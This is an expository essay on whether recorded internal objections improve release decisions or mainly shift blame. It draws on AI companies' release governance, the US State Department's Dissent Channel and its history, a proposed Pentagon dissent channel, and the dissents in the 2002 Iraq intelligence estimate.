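# Recorded internal dissent and decisions to release AI systems

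## What a recorded objection is, and two accounts of what it does

A recorded objection is a written statement that a particular decision is wrong, which an organisation keeps on file with the decision. The writer may sign it or stay anonymous. Some organisations also run a dissent channel, a formal route for staff to send an objection past their own managers to someone who must receive it. American diplomats have had one since the Vietnam War, the US nuclear regulator set one up in 1980, and NASA added one after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a review of six federal agencies for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, found that agencies usually set up these channels after a disaster or a scandal.

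AI companies face the same problem when they decide whether to release a system, meaning to make it available to the public, to customers or to their own staff. People inside the company sometimes think a release is a mistake. If they say so in writing and someone senior has to answer, the decision may improve, or everyone may just know in advance who will take the blame.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risk of catastrophe and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues comment on the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the comments to the board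 and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose board members. The reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model, so they are only loosely tied to any single release, though the officer's duties also include approving deployments. OpenAI divides the work similarly under its *Preparedness Framework*. A panel of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

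An Anthropic engineer who thinks a model should not be released could say so in the comment round, and the objection would reach the people who decide, but the process does not require them to answer it. People whose signatures the process requires have more power because they can refuse to sign. A non-concurrence is a refusal to give a required signature before the decision is final. The Responsible Scaling Officer could refuse, and so could the board or the trust when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. An override occurs when leaders go ahead despite a recorded objection.

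On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported fears among staff at both companies about models still in the laboratory. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The order of these events alone is poor evidence that the first led to the second. A fear that someone shares with a journalist also doesn't count as a recorded objection, because nobody inside the company is obliged to reply to it.

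### Disagreement and whistleblowing

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation. An objector may suspect no wrongdoing, because a company can follow its safety policy fully, test its model honestly, and still misjudge the risk. Anthropic's policy has a separate procedure for breaches. Staff can report possible noncompliance by name or anonymously, and the company promises to investigate, document its findings and update the board every quarter. An employee who believes the company followed the policy but reached the wrong answer has no breach to report under that procedure.

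US law draws the same line, to the objector's disadvantage. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach explain that a federal employee who discloses a bad policy gets whistleblower protection only by showing that the policy's impropriety is not "debatable among reasonable people". Most release decisions worth arguing about are debatable in that sense. A different clause of the law might cover someone who uses an official dissent channel, but in 2018 the federal office that handles such complaints called the point untested. Inspectors general, who investigate waste, fraud and broken rules, stay out of policy disputes. An objector therefore depends largely on the employer's goodwill. One likely result is a chilling effect, where staff keep silent because they expect punishment, whether or not it would have come.

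Dissent channels also differ in what happens after an objection arrives. In a reporting mechanism, the only duty is to make sure that leaders see the objection and reply. The State Department's Dissent Channel is the best-known example. In a resolution mechanism, someone investigates the disputed point and reaches a finding, as at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Resolution is slower and takes more of leaders' time, but Van Schooten and Schwellenbach judge it much more likely to lead to a change that an outsider can identify. Resolution mechanisms exist mostly where disputes are technical, which makes sense because an investigator can check whether engineers tested a valve properly but can't really issue a finding that a war is unwise.

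An argument about an AI release may contain both sorts of dispute, sometimes in one memo. A second team could run more tests to settle, or at least narrow, a dispute over whether the first testers drew out everything the model can do. More tests also help in deciding whether the remaining risk is worth taking, but only up to a point, after which somebody has to make a judgment.

### The case that objections improve decisions

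The simplest reason to want objections is that they give leaders information. News reaches the top of a large organisation through layers of managers, any of whom may soften it. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966, described how this happened in the US government in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Career diplomats wrote cautiously because they remembered what Senate committees had done to colleagues who reported frankly from China in the 1940s. When someone drafted a candid cable about the strength of the Viet Cong, the ambassador in Saigon refused to approve it. As an issue grew more sensitive and moved up the hierarchy, the specialists dropped out of the discussion and tired generalists took over. The State Department created its Dissent Channel after the Secretary of State, William Rogers, found that he wasn't getting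 accurate information about the war. A channel that bypasses managers at least delivers objections in the objectors' own words.

Having to reply also matters. A written argument that needs an answer is harder to dismiss than a remark in a corridor, because the leader has to find the weak step in it and may discover that there isn't one. In early 2013 the diplomat David Holmes used the Dissent Channel to argue that the State Department's overlapping offices for Afghanistan and Pakistan were hampering its work in South Asia. His message reached the Secretary of State, and the American Foreign Service Association, which represents diplomats, gave him an award and credited him in the citation with prompting a rethink. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the credit comes from the association that gave him the award, and the special representative's post he had criticised was not abolished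 until the following administration. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach quote a former diplomat, Elizabeth Shackelford, who thought the channel was more like a shredder than a suggestion box, and they found few public successes of this kind at any agency.

A recorded objection also has an effect that doesn't depend on anyone reading it at the time. A leader who knows that an inquiry, a court or a reporter may later open the file has a reason to check the facts before signing. This probably works best with named risk acceptance, a written statement in which an identified decision-maker accepts the risk that the objectors describe. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company documents why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. If a dated objection is kept with such a document, a later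 reader can see quite precisely what the company knew and why it went ahead.

### The case that they shift blame

Thomson wanted to explain how a government with plenty of intelligent doubters had still escalated the Vietnam War. He described a process he called "the domestication of dissenters", using George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, as his main example. Once Ball began to voice doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate, and they periodically asked him to speak his piece as the escalation went on. Ball, Thomson assumed, felt that he had fought for the right side, and the others felt that they had given the case against the war a full hearing. The war continued, with very little unpleasantness among them. President Johnson supposedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he too felt a sense of dignity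 when his boss called him his "favorite dove".

The administration also had these men respond to critics of the war, because they understood the critics. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, a doubter who had worked on Indochina since the mid-1950s, spent about three quarters of his time on public relations for the war, drafting replies to prominent opponents and meeting delegations of clergy and academics. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

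Thomson attributed their decision to stay to the "effectiveness" trap. An official who objects too loudly won't be heard on later issues, so he gives way on the current one to keep his influence, and the same reasoning applies each time a new issue comes up. The economist Albert Hirschman took up Thomson's argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about when members of a failing organisation leave and when they stay and complain. He gave two reasons why the licensed dissenter loses his power. If everybody knows what Ball is going to say, they can discount it in advance. And by agreeing to play the loyal member of the team, he gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

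This is one insider's recollection, published during the war he opposed. Thomson conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet, and there is no way to test that.

Ball's dissent mostly made people feel better. Written dissent can do that too, and after a failure it also lets the leader show that she heard the other side and the objector show that he warned her. Blame shifting means using a record this way, to move responsibility for a bad outcome without changing the decision. Sometimes the transfer is official, as when a British civil servant who doubts a spending plan asks the minister for a written order and the minister then answers for the plan. Often it is tacit, and it can suit both parties. An objector who mainly wants cover will file an objection to anything that might conceivably go wrong, because failing to object could end his career and a needless objection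 would do him little harm.

In both accounts, the leader fears later blame. That fear makes her careful in the first account, while in the second it leads her to collect documents to protect herself. The accounts differ on whether the fear ever changes her decisions, and people outside the organization can see some signs of whether it does.

| What to look at | If objections improve decisions | If they mostly shift blame |
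| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision itself | Some releases stop, slip or go out with new safeguards, more often than similar releases that drew no objection | Leaders override nearly everything, and any concessions are cosmetic |
| Timing | Staff file while leaders can still change course | Objections arrive after leaders have made up their minds |
| The reply | Takes up the argument; sometimes new tests follow | A polite acknowledgement |
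| Who objects | Different people, on subjects they know | The same familiar doubters, or everyone as a matter of routine |
| When anyone rereads the file | Before the next similar decision | After a failure, in an inquiry or a lawsuit |

### Why it is hard to tell

The first row matters most and is the hardest to fill in. If a company holds a model back after an objection, nobody finds out whether the model would have done harm. If the company releases it and something terrible happens, investigators search the files and find the objection. Almost nobody searches the files of releases that went fine, so warnings that turned out to be wrong are rarely found.

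Counting objections doesn't help much either, because a low count can have different explanations. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found that staff use most federal dissent channels infrequently. Many employees attributed this to fear and futility, while some former senior officials suggested that people may be comfortable disagreeing in less formal ways. When a manager fixes a problem after an informal conversation, no objection is recorded.

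This invented example shows how far the evidence can mislead even when the objectors are good at their job. A company considers 100 releases, 5 of which would prove harmful. Staff object to 4 of those 5 and to 19 of the 95 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff object | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| No objection | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Before anyone speaks, the chance that a given release is harmful is 5%. An objection raises it to 4 in 23, about 17%, and the absence of one lowers it to 1 in 77, about 1.3%. Objections are therefore very informative, but when a leader overrides every one, the release is still harmless 19 times out of 23. After her first three overrides, the odds are slightly better than even that she has seen no harm, and by then she may have started to distrust people who object.

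Whether she is wrong to override depends on the stakes. Suppose a harmless release has benefit B and a harmful one does harm H. Releasing all 23 disputed models yields 19B − 4H, so stopping them is better if H is more than 4.75 times B. Without any objections to go on, stopping a release would be better only if H were more than 19 times B. If H is 10 times B, releasing everything yields 95B − 50B = 45B, while heeding the objections yields 76B − 10B = 66B, so the channel improves the result by 21B. If H is only 3 times B, she should override the objections to all 23 models, however carefully she reads them. A record of constant overrides therefore can't show on its own that she wasn't listening.

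The figures also depend on why people file objections. Suppose staff who want to protect themselves from blame start objecting to half of the other 76 harmless releases. Now 61 releases have an objection and 4 of them are harmful, which is just under 7%, hardly worse than the 5% she started with. A chilling effect makes the absence of an objection uninformative too. If everyone is too frightened to object, the chance that a release without an objection is harmful goes back to 5%.

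If the leader overrode every objection to the same 100 releases, a journalist who later studied the five disasters would find a recorded warning for four of them and write, accurately, that the company knew. A manager who studied the 23 warnings would find that 19 were false alarms and conclude, also accurately, that staff object too much. If the leader had instead heeded every objection, the record would show 23 cancelled releases that nobody could prove dangerous and one disaster that nobody had objected to.

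## The US State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have used the Dissent Channel for more than fifty years, so it should be a good place to look for evidence that recorded objections change decisions. Leaders have to do fairly little in response to a dissent, and the disputed policy goes ahead while they prepare a reply.

### From the Cambodia letter to a formal channel

In the 1960s the embassy in Saigon blocked or softened pessimistic reports, as Thomson complained at the time. Kopp's *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service* quotes Lars Hydle, a young political officer there in 1967, who remembered colleagues rewriting reports to make the South Vietnamese government look better. His superiors told him that bad news might leak and hurt the policy. Also in 1967, Secretary of State Dean Rusk created the Open Forum, a volunteer group of younger officers who were supposed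 to bring new ideas into policy debates.

In the spring of 1970 President Nixon sent troops into Cambodia, and a group of diplomats wrote to Secretary of State William Rogers to protest. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) reports that 20 Foreign Service officers (career diplomats) signed the letter, while Kopp counts about 250 employees, 50 of them Foreign Service officers. The letter reached the press, and Nixon telephoned a senior official, U. Alexis Johnson, in the middle of the night to demand that he fire the signers. Johnson later told the journalist Kai Bird that he had put the president off (Bird, 1984, *Dissent in the Foreign Service*). The signers kept their jobs.

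The department was already in the middle of a management reform, which produced more than 500 recommendations. One was that officers should be free to submit a dissenting statement. *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Berndt and Holzer, traces how the department put this into practice. In February 1971 the department added that freedom to its Foreign Affairs Manual, without explaining who would receive a dissent or what they should do with it. Instructions issued in November emphasized keeping dissent "in-house", at least at first. The chair of the Open Forum objected that the department still didn't have to act on anything, and asked for an office with a duty to distribute and answer each message. In April 1972 the department formally created the Dissent Channel and gave that duty to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's strategy office, which still has it.

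The channel offered something to both the younger officers, who wanted their superiors to answer them, and the superiors, who wanted to keep the next letter out of the newspapers.

### What happens to a message

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the department's manual, sets out the procedure. Only staff who are American citizens may use the channel, which excludes contractors, retired diplomats and most locally hired embassy staff. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), a briefing for members of Congress, put the number of locally employed staff at 50,400, about two thirds of the workforce. A dissent message must concern a substantive question of foreign policy. Complaints about management and reports of fraud or lawbreaking go elsewhere.

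1. The author tries ordinary channels first. The Dissent Channel is for views that he or she can't get across fully or in time any other way.
2. The author writes a telegram or memo, under his or her own name. No superior has to approve it. An ambassador who receives one for transmission must send it on promptly, and doing so doesn't imply agreement.
3. The Policy Planning Staff can reject a message that falls outside the rules. Otherwise it immediately sends copies to the Secretary of State and the chair of the Open Forum, and to three other senior people: the Deputy Secretary, the Executive Secretary and the department's top official for political affairs.
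4. The director of Policy Planning acknowledges the message within two working days.
5. The director sends a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, after clearing it with the chair of the Open Forum.

The channel's deadline for a reply is sixty working days, or twelve weeks. An AI company with the same deadline could release a model long before anyone answered the objection to it. The replies also vary in quality. In March 1973, the State Department wrote back to an officer who had used the channel to argue about the release of unclassified material. The letter began by reminding him of the manual's rule for marking documents.

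The rules forbid any penalty for using the channel. Supervisors may not criticise an employee's use of it in an evaluation or mark someone down for the opinions in a message. The department's inspector general investigates complaints. Offenders may be reprimanded, suspended or dismissed, and can also face civil or, in rare cases, criminal penalties. Leaking a message or naming its author to unauthorised people is an offence under the same rules. This confidentiality protects the author, but it also shields the leadership from scrutiny because hardly anyone learns what it decided to ignore.

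The ban on reprisal dates from 1971, but Bird found several cases from the following decade in which it didn't work. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the Cyprus desk, used the channel to protest against Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's policy there. He lost the post within days, and the reply he got five months later only acknowledged receipt. He became an ambassador after Kissinger had left. Allen Harris, who reported on human rights in Argentina, used the channel after falling out with his ambassador. He got very poor ratings and had not been promoted by 1984.

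The best-documented case is Arthur Purcell's. He was a labour officer in Melbourne whose ambassador disagreed with his analysis of Australian trade unions, sent his annual report to Washington with a note disowning it, and had the embassy write another. When the embassy stopped forwarding his work, Purcell sent it through the Dissent Channel and received the worst rating of his career. He took early retirement at the end of 1977. A year later the Foreign Service Grievance Board ruled that his use of the channel was proper, that his superiors had penalised him for it, and that the department should remove the ratings from his file. Purcell also wanted letters of reprimand for the people responsible, but the board refused because the two ambassadors were political appointees and had no personnel files to hold the letters.

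These procedures were still in place in 2017, when the Congressional Research Service described the same deadlines. The channel still exists, at least in the department's written rules. The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), a chapter of the manual dated September 2026, exempts messages in the "internal dissent channel" from the advance review that it requires for public statements. The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026) counts 43 substantive changes to the manual's personnel rules since early 2025 and describes none to the channel. This is only weak evidence that the channel's own rules are unchanged, since they are in a different volume.

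### How often diplomats use it

The most authoritative figures come from Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holzer, who oversaw the channel when she helped run the Policy Planning Staff. They report 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. The department had about 25,000 American diplomats and civil servants in 2017, so the average is roughly one message a year for every 2,800 of them. Each memo counts as one message, even if a thousand people sign it.

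Other totals are lower:

| Source | Period | Messages | In 1977 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | 1971 to November 1984 | 123 | 28 |
| Congressional Research Service | 1971 to 1995 | more than 200 | not given |
| Berndt and Holzer | retired files, as of 2023 | 404 | 33 |

Published counts of Dissent Channel messages differ mostly because they cover different periods. Bird's count of 123 messages stops in 1984, so people who cite it as the channel's total leave out all later messages. The difference in periods cannot explain why there are two figures for 1977. The department keeps the messages classified, so outsiders have had to rely on interviews and internal sources, and they may not have agreed on what to include. Sources also disagree about the first message. Bird found none in 1971 and four in 1972, while Berndt and Holzer count five over the two years. The extra one may well be a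 telegram from East Pakistan sent a year before the channel formally existed.

A peak in dissent messages can mean that staff trust the channel or that the ordinary channels have broken down, and the 1977 peak was probably some of both. Jimmy Carter had just become president, and Bird's interviewees agreed that his administration encouraged dissent, or at least didn't stigmatise it. But Purcell alone sent as many as a dozen messages that year, more than a third of the record total, because his embassy was suppressing his reports.

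A low count can be just as misleading. Bird found five messages in 1983 and three by November 1984, and concluded that the channel was dying. The elected chair of the Open Forum, John Reinertson, blamed fear. Alfred Atherton, the head of the Foreign Service, suggested that officers needed the channel less because other ways of raising alternatives were working. The decline didn't last. If Bird's count is comparable with the later one, diplomats sent about 280 messages over the next 33 years, or between eight and nine a year.

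### Four messages

In March 1971 Pakistan's army began killing large numbers of Bengalis in what was then East Pakistan. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, reported the killings and urged Washington to condemn them. On 6 April his staff sent a formal dissent asking the government to take a stand. Blood didn't sign it but added a note of support. Nixon and his national security adviser, Kissinger, didn't change course. They were using Pakistan's president as a secret go-between with China. Neither Blood nor the Secretary of State knew this, so the dissent couldn't address it. Kissinger suspected that Blood's staff had written the dissent in order to leak it.

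The administration pressed Rogers to transfer Blood, who went back to Washington, where his career stalled. The diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), gave Blood an award for constructive dissent that year. Rogers, who by Kissinger's account had called the telegram "outrageous", presided at the ceremony. One of the signers, Howard Schaffer, later became ambassador to Bangladesh, the country whose independence the telegram had predicted. The telegram was right about the killing and the outcome, but it had no effect on the decision.

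The usual example of a successful dissent message is one from 1992 that protested American inaction in the Bosnian war. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing, people have credited it as an impetus for the Dayton Accords, which ended the war in 1995. The briefing doesn't identify who gave it that credit or how the message influenced policy. The Accords came three years later, under a different president. In April 1993 a dozen officials were still writing to the new Secretary of State to ask for military action, and three more officials resigned over the policy that August, after one had resigned the year before. This suggests that the message hadn't won the argument by then. By the time of the Dayton talks, Bosnian Serb forces had massacred about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, NATO had bombed those forces, and Croatian and Bosnian troops had driven them out of a lot of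 territory. These events explain the change in American policy well enough without the message.

The message might still have helped build pressure for intervention, but it leaked, so any such pressure may have come from the newspapers. The briefing doesn't name the people who wrote the message, so their careers can't be compared with Blood's. The case is weak support for the channel's reputation.

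In January 2017 President Trump suspended entry to the United States for citizens of seven Muslim-majority countries. Within days about 1,000 State Department employees had reportedly signed a message arguing that the ban would not make the country safer and proposing alternatives. Drafts travelled between embassies "like a chain letter", according to the New York Times, which published a version without the signatures. Sean Spicer, the White House spokesman, said the signers "should either get with the program, or they can go". The manual prohibits anyone from discouraging use of the channel, but Spicer was not a State Department employee.

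Federal courts blocked the order within about a week, which led the administration to issue a narrower one in March. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the dissent message had influenced the administration. It found the same for a 2016 message in which 51 diplomats asked for a tougher line on Syria, and for several messages on the Iraq war. Kopp thinks that mass signatures ruin a dissent message, because they make a leak nearly certain and turn an argument for the Secretary into a public petition. That seems right about persuasion. A thousand names show a leader how widely her staff share a view, but they don't improve the argument, and after the leak she can't concede the point without a public defeat.

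The fourth message had a better chance of being acted on because it was about timing and logistics. On 13 July 2021, 23 American staff at the embassy in Kabul signed a warning cable to Secretary of State Antony Blinken. The Wall Street Journal, which revealed the cable the following month, reported that the signers predicted rapid Taliban gains and a possible collapse soon after 31 August, the deadline for American troops to leave, and that they wanted a faster evacuation. Blinken told Congress that September that he had read and answered the cable, that the signers were worried about what would happen after the troops had left, and that the department was already doing several of the things they asked for.

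The record partly supports him. On 14 July the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked for the United States. The cable had been sent only a day earlier, so planning for the flights must have started before it. The State Department's *After Action Review on Afghanistan* (2022) describes a task force that helped 1,962 visa applicants and relatives to leave in late July and early August. At the beginning of August the administration also opened a refugee route for other Afghans with American ties.

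But the department didn't act as though it had only weeks. It failed to set up a broader crisis task force as the Taliban advanced. It also let the embassy's normal summer rotation go ahead, so the head of the consular section and the senior security officer had been in Kabul for a few weeks at most when the Taliban arrived. The review concluded that "there was not a sufficient sense of urgency". Kabul fell on 15 August, 23 working days after the cable and before even the shorter deadline for a reply. The signers had expected the city to hold out longer. A leader who fully accepted their warning would still not have finished moving people out in time, though she would have moved more of them before the city fell.

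It is hard to say more about the cable's effect because the department published the review's findings and conclusion but withheld the 64 pages of narrative between them. The published pages don't mention the cable. The reviewers recommended that the Policy Planning Staff lead a "red team" to challenge the assumptions behind policy. That office had received the Kabul cable a month before the city fell. A red team would have to test an assumption, while the Dissent Channel requires only a reply to the person who questioned it.

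In 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed the cable. The department offered a briefing and a written summary instead, arguing that handing over dissents would make staff less candid. It agreed to show the cable after McCaul threatened to hold Blinken in contempt. McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat read it that May with the signers' names blacked out, and the other members got access later. McCaul's side then cited it as evidence that Blinken had known the danger and moved too slowly.

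The cable thus had more effect on who was blamed than on the evacuation itself, and the blame reached the Secretary. A Secretary who remembers that may take the next warning more seriously, but staff may also hesitate to write one, knowing that Congress could read it. The Congressional Research Service had warned of this possible chilling effect in 2017.

### A safety valve or a slow influence

The historian Hannah Gurman, who wrote *The Dissent Papers* (2012), thinks the channel was useful to the department mainly for containing dissent. As Kopp quotes her, it let the department formally encourage dissent while "deflating the most serious threat posed by internal dissenters", by which she meant public repudiation of the policy. This resembles the treatment of George Ball, whose colleagues regularly heard his doubts about Vietnam and carried on with the war.

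Good evidence supports this account of why the department built the channel. The Cambodia letter had leaked, the first instructions stressed keeping dissent internal, and in November 1971 the New York Times suggested that the channel's purpose was to curb leaks. Thirteen years later, some members of the Open Forum made the same complaint. They called the channel a management tool for "letting the system vent bottled-up pressures" and charged that the Secretary never saw the messages. Secretary of State George Shultz arrived late to the meeting where they presented their proposals and spoke briefly about the importance of not leaking.

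The channel has a poor record of preventing leaks, though, since the messages on Bosnia, Syria, the travel ban and Kabul all got out. Its purpose in 1971 also doesn't establish what happened to the messages afterwards, and Berndt and Holzer disagree with Gurman about that. They maintain that dissents often feed into discussions already under way, prompt a policy review or shift a timetable. Some dissenters have met the Secretary. A message that fails may still affect how leaders think about the same problem years later, and Berndt and Holzer report that recent messages have led to new policies, which remain classified.

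They also point out that most disagreement in the department happens in meetings and memos, and that the channel is for people who have exhausted those. This matters for judging its success rate, because most dissents will fail even in a well-run channel if it receives only arguments that have already failed everywhere else.

Bird's interviews give them some support, on a small scale. After a warning from Panama, the department put up signs for American travellers on a dangerous stretch of highway. A cable from Geneva in 1984 attacked a blanket rule against new United Nations spending, and after two rounds of argument among senior officials the author won one exception. In the most impressive case, which the dissenters eventually lost, some junior officers in the Carter years objected to a vote that would let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. Their superior Don McHenry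 disagreed with them, but he thought the argument deserved a hearing and helped them redraft it. The message persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, until the officials responsible for East Asia changed his mind back. The case shows how much depended on a superior's willingness to improve an argument he thought was wrong.

One of Bird's interviewees, a veteran desk officer in Washington, had a more mundane explanation for the many failures. He was too busy to read embassy cables at all. He thought the action memo, on which a policymaker has to tick yes or no, was what made a difference. A dissent message usually arrives separately from the memo, and often after someone has ticked it.

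Because the records are classified, outsiders cannot work out how often the channel changes anything. In 2018 the department released many of the early messages and replies, all of them at least 35 years old. Public evidence about later decades comes from leaks, interviews and officials' statements, each of which is skewed. Messages tend to leak when the dispute is bitter and the author is losing, so the famous ones are mostly failures. Officials who ran the channel have reason to remember its successes. Outsiders cannot check the claim that recent messages led to new policies, or calculate what share of the 404 did.

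If dissent messages and their replies were fully disclosed, a historian could see how long the replies took and whether they addressed the argument. Outsiders can already check this for some disputes at the US nuclear regulator. The historian still couldn't tell from the file what the Secretary would have done without the message. For example, even a handwritten note from the Secretary agreeing with the entire Bosnia message wouldn't prove that it led to the Dayton peace agreement.

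### Candour since 2025

In March 2025 ten officers from the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) used the channel to oppose USAID's closure. The administration closed the agency anyway. *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (Parkhomenko, 2026) records that AFSA, their union, gave the officers an award and published their names. The union's magazine, The Foreign Service Journal (2026), credits the message with prompting questions from Congress. Eric Burkett, who helped write it, was proud of it "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". Andrea Capellán, another of the writers, recalled that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the message existed. If that is accurate, the channel failed to provide the one thing it promises, a senior official who receives the objection and answers it.

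A few months later the department rewrote its criteria for promotion. The Foreign Service Journal's *State Department Changes Core Precepts* (2025) reports that they now include "fidelity" and "zealously executing" policy goals. A senior official told Fox News it was "unbelievable" that fidelity hadn't been a criterion before, and said officers should be judged on how faithfully they represent the country. Diplomats can argue against a policy and still carry it out faithfully, as they have always had to do. But a promotion panel could now mark a known dissenter down for lack of fidelity without ever mentioning the Dissent Channel. That would leave much less evidence than the ratings that Purcell got overturned.

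AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey of active-duty members, ran from 19 August to 19 September 2026 and drew 1,061 responses. Some respondents said field reports now have to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news goes unreported. Others described political appointees checking up on them online. Diplomats made a similar complaint when the channel was new. In one early message to the State Department, an officer who had reported from Vietnam described frequent omissions and a steady slant in what the embassy sent home. Such pressure undermines formal dissent before anyone files it, because a Secretary who reads only softened reports has less reason to believe the rare message that contradicts them.

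The survey can't establish how common the pressure is. AFSA is a union that lost its bargaining rights under this administration and is lobbying Congress to restore them. Its respondents were members who chose to answer. Diplomats with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, although the most frightened may not have.

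## Written dissent in military and intelligence decisions

Unlike diplomats, American soldiers and civilian Pentagon employees had no protected channel for objecting to a policy when Van Schooten and Schwellenbach reviewed federal dissent channels in July 2020. In 2012, Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Davis had instead published an article accusing military leaders of deceiving the public about the war in Afghanistan. He got a lot of press attention and gave classified briefings to members of Congress, but almost nothing changed. In 2019 the Washington Post published confidential interviews in which senior diplomats and officers had told an inspector general, who had no say in the policy, that they deeply doubted the aims of the same war.

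### A channel for the Pentagon

In 2019 two Democratic members of the House, Dan Kildee and Jackie Speier, tried to amend the annual defence bill to create a dissent channel. The House never voted on the amendment, although people usually describe the attempt as a defeat in Congress. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may debate. Its *H.R. 2500—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019) lists this one as "Submitted" and hundreds of others as "Made in Order".

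Kildee tried again a year later and got further. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 6395—William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) shows that the committee cleared his amendment for the floor. On 20 July 2020 the chair of the Armed Services Committee, Adam Smith, offered 239 amendments as a single package. The Congressional Record (2020) prints them in alphabetical order of sponsor, starting with Hastings and Hayes, so Kildee's was very probably among them. The rules allowed thirty minutes of debate for the whole package, an average of about seven and a half seconds per amendment. The defence bill became law the following January, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have set up a dissent channel then or since.

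The sponsors argued in 2019 that private dissent would give commanders a wider range of views. They called the State Department's dissent channel "successful", though that overstates its record. David Barno, a retired Army lieutenant general, recommended a military version the same year in an article with Nora Bensahel.

Kildee's proposal covered opinions about national security policy and gave nobody permission to disobey an order, which weakens the objection that armies depend on obedience. Diplomats, too, have to carry out policies they have objected to.

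Preserving civilian control of the military is a more serious problem. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies relations between soldiers and governments, argues that elected civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers should advise them and then carry out even a bad decision. A general's written objection can threaten this arrangement in a way that a diplomat's usually can't, because voters tend to trust generals more than politicians about wars. In April 1951 the Republican leader in the House read out a letter from General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to widen the Korean War against President Truman's wishes. Truman dismissed him six days later. A confidential channel might give officers a better outlet than letters to politicians, but it would also produce a file of signed objections that somebody could leak.

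On the other hand, civilians can't control a war sensibly if they don't know what their officers think. H. R. McMaster, then an Army major, argued in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, failed to give President Johnson and Congress their frank views as the United States escalated the war in Vietnam. Congress had by then accepted the principle for the most senior officers. A 1986 law lets any of the Joint Chiefs who disagrees with the chairman's advice to the president submit a separate opinion, which the chairman must present at the same time as his own. That is much better timing than a reply within sixty working days. But only the Joint Chiefs can use this procedure, so it doesn't help a lower-ranking officer, such as a major, who thinks a campaign is failing.

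### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

Intelligence agencies have an older practice of printing disagreement in the assessment itself. A National Intelligence Estimate is the American agencies' joint judgment on a question. A senior analyst supervises the draft, agency representatives go through it together, and the agency heads approve it. An agency that can't accept a judgment may add a dissent under its own name. Officials used to call this "taking a footnote", although by 2002 the dissents were often whole paragraphs in the main text.

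In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, Democratic senators asked US intelligence agencies for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies finished it in about three weeks. Most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade. They based much of this judgment on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

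The Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed about the tubes. The walls were too thick for an efficient centrifuge, and the dimensions and alloy matched those of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, known as INR, agreed about the tubes and also didn't think the evidence added up to a "compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme.

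| Who objected | What they disputed | Where the objection stood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INR | That Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme | In a box at the end of the key judgments, with a pointer from the opening paragraph |
| Energy Department | That the tubes were for centrifuges | In brackets in the key judgments, with more detail further on |
| Air Force intelligence | That Iraq was building drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons | In the key judgments |
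| INR | That Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa | In an annex, about 60 pages after the passage on uranium |

Three of these objections were in the summary at the front. Only INR's objection to the claim about African uranium was hard to find. INR called the claim "highly dubious", but its comment was in a text box about the aluminium tubes. President Bush repeated a version of the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003, and the White House withdrew it that July.

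The Energy Department weakened its objection by agreeing that Iraq had restarted the programme, even though it rejected the most important evidence. One of its analysts later told a presidential commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, that the department hadn't wanted to come out before the war and say that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme. This left INR, one of the smallest agencies, alone in rejecting the main nuclear judgment.

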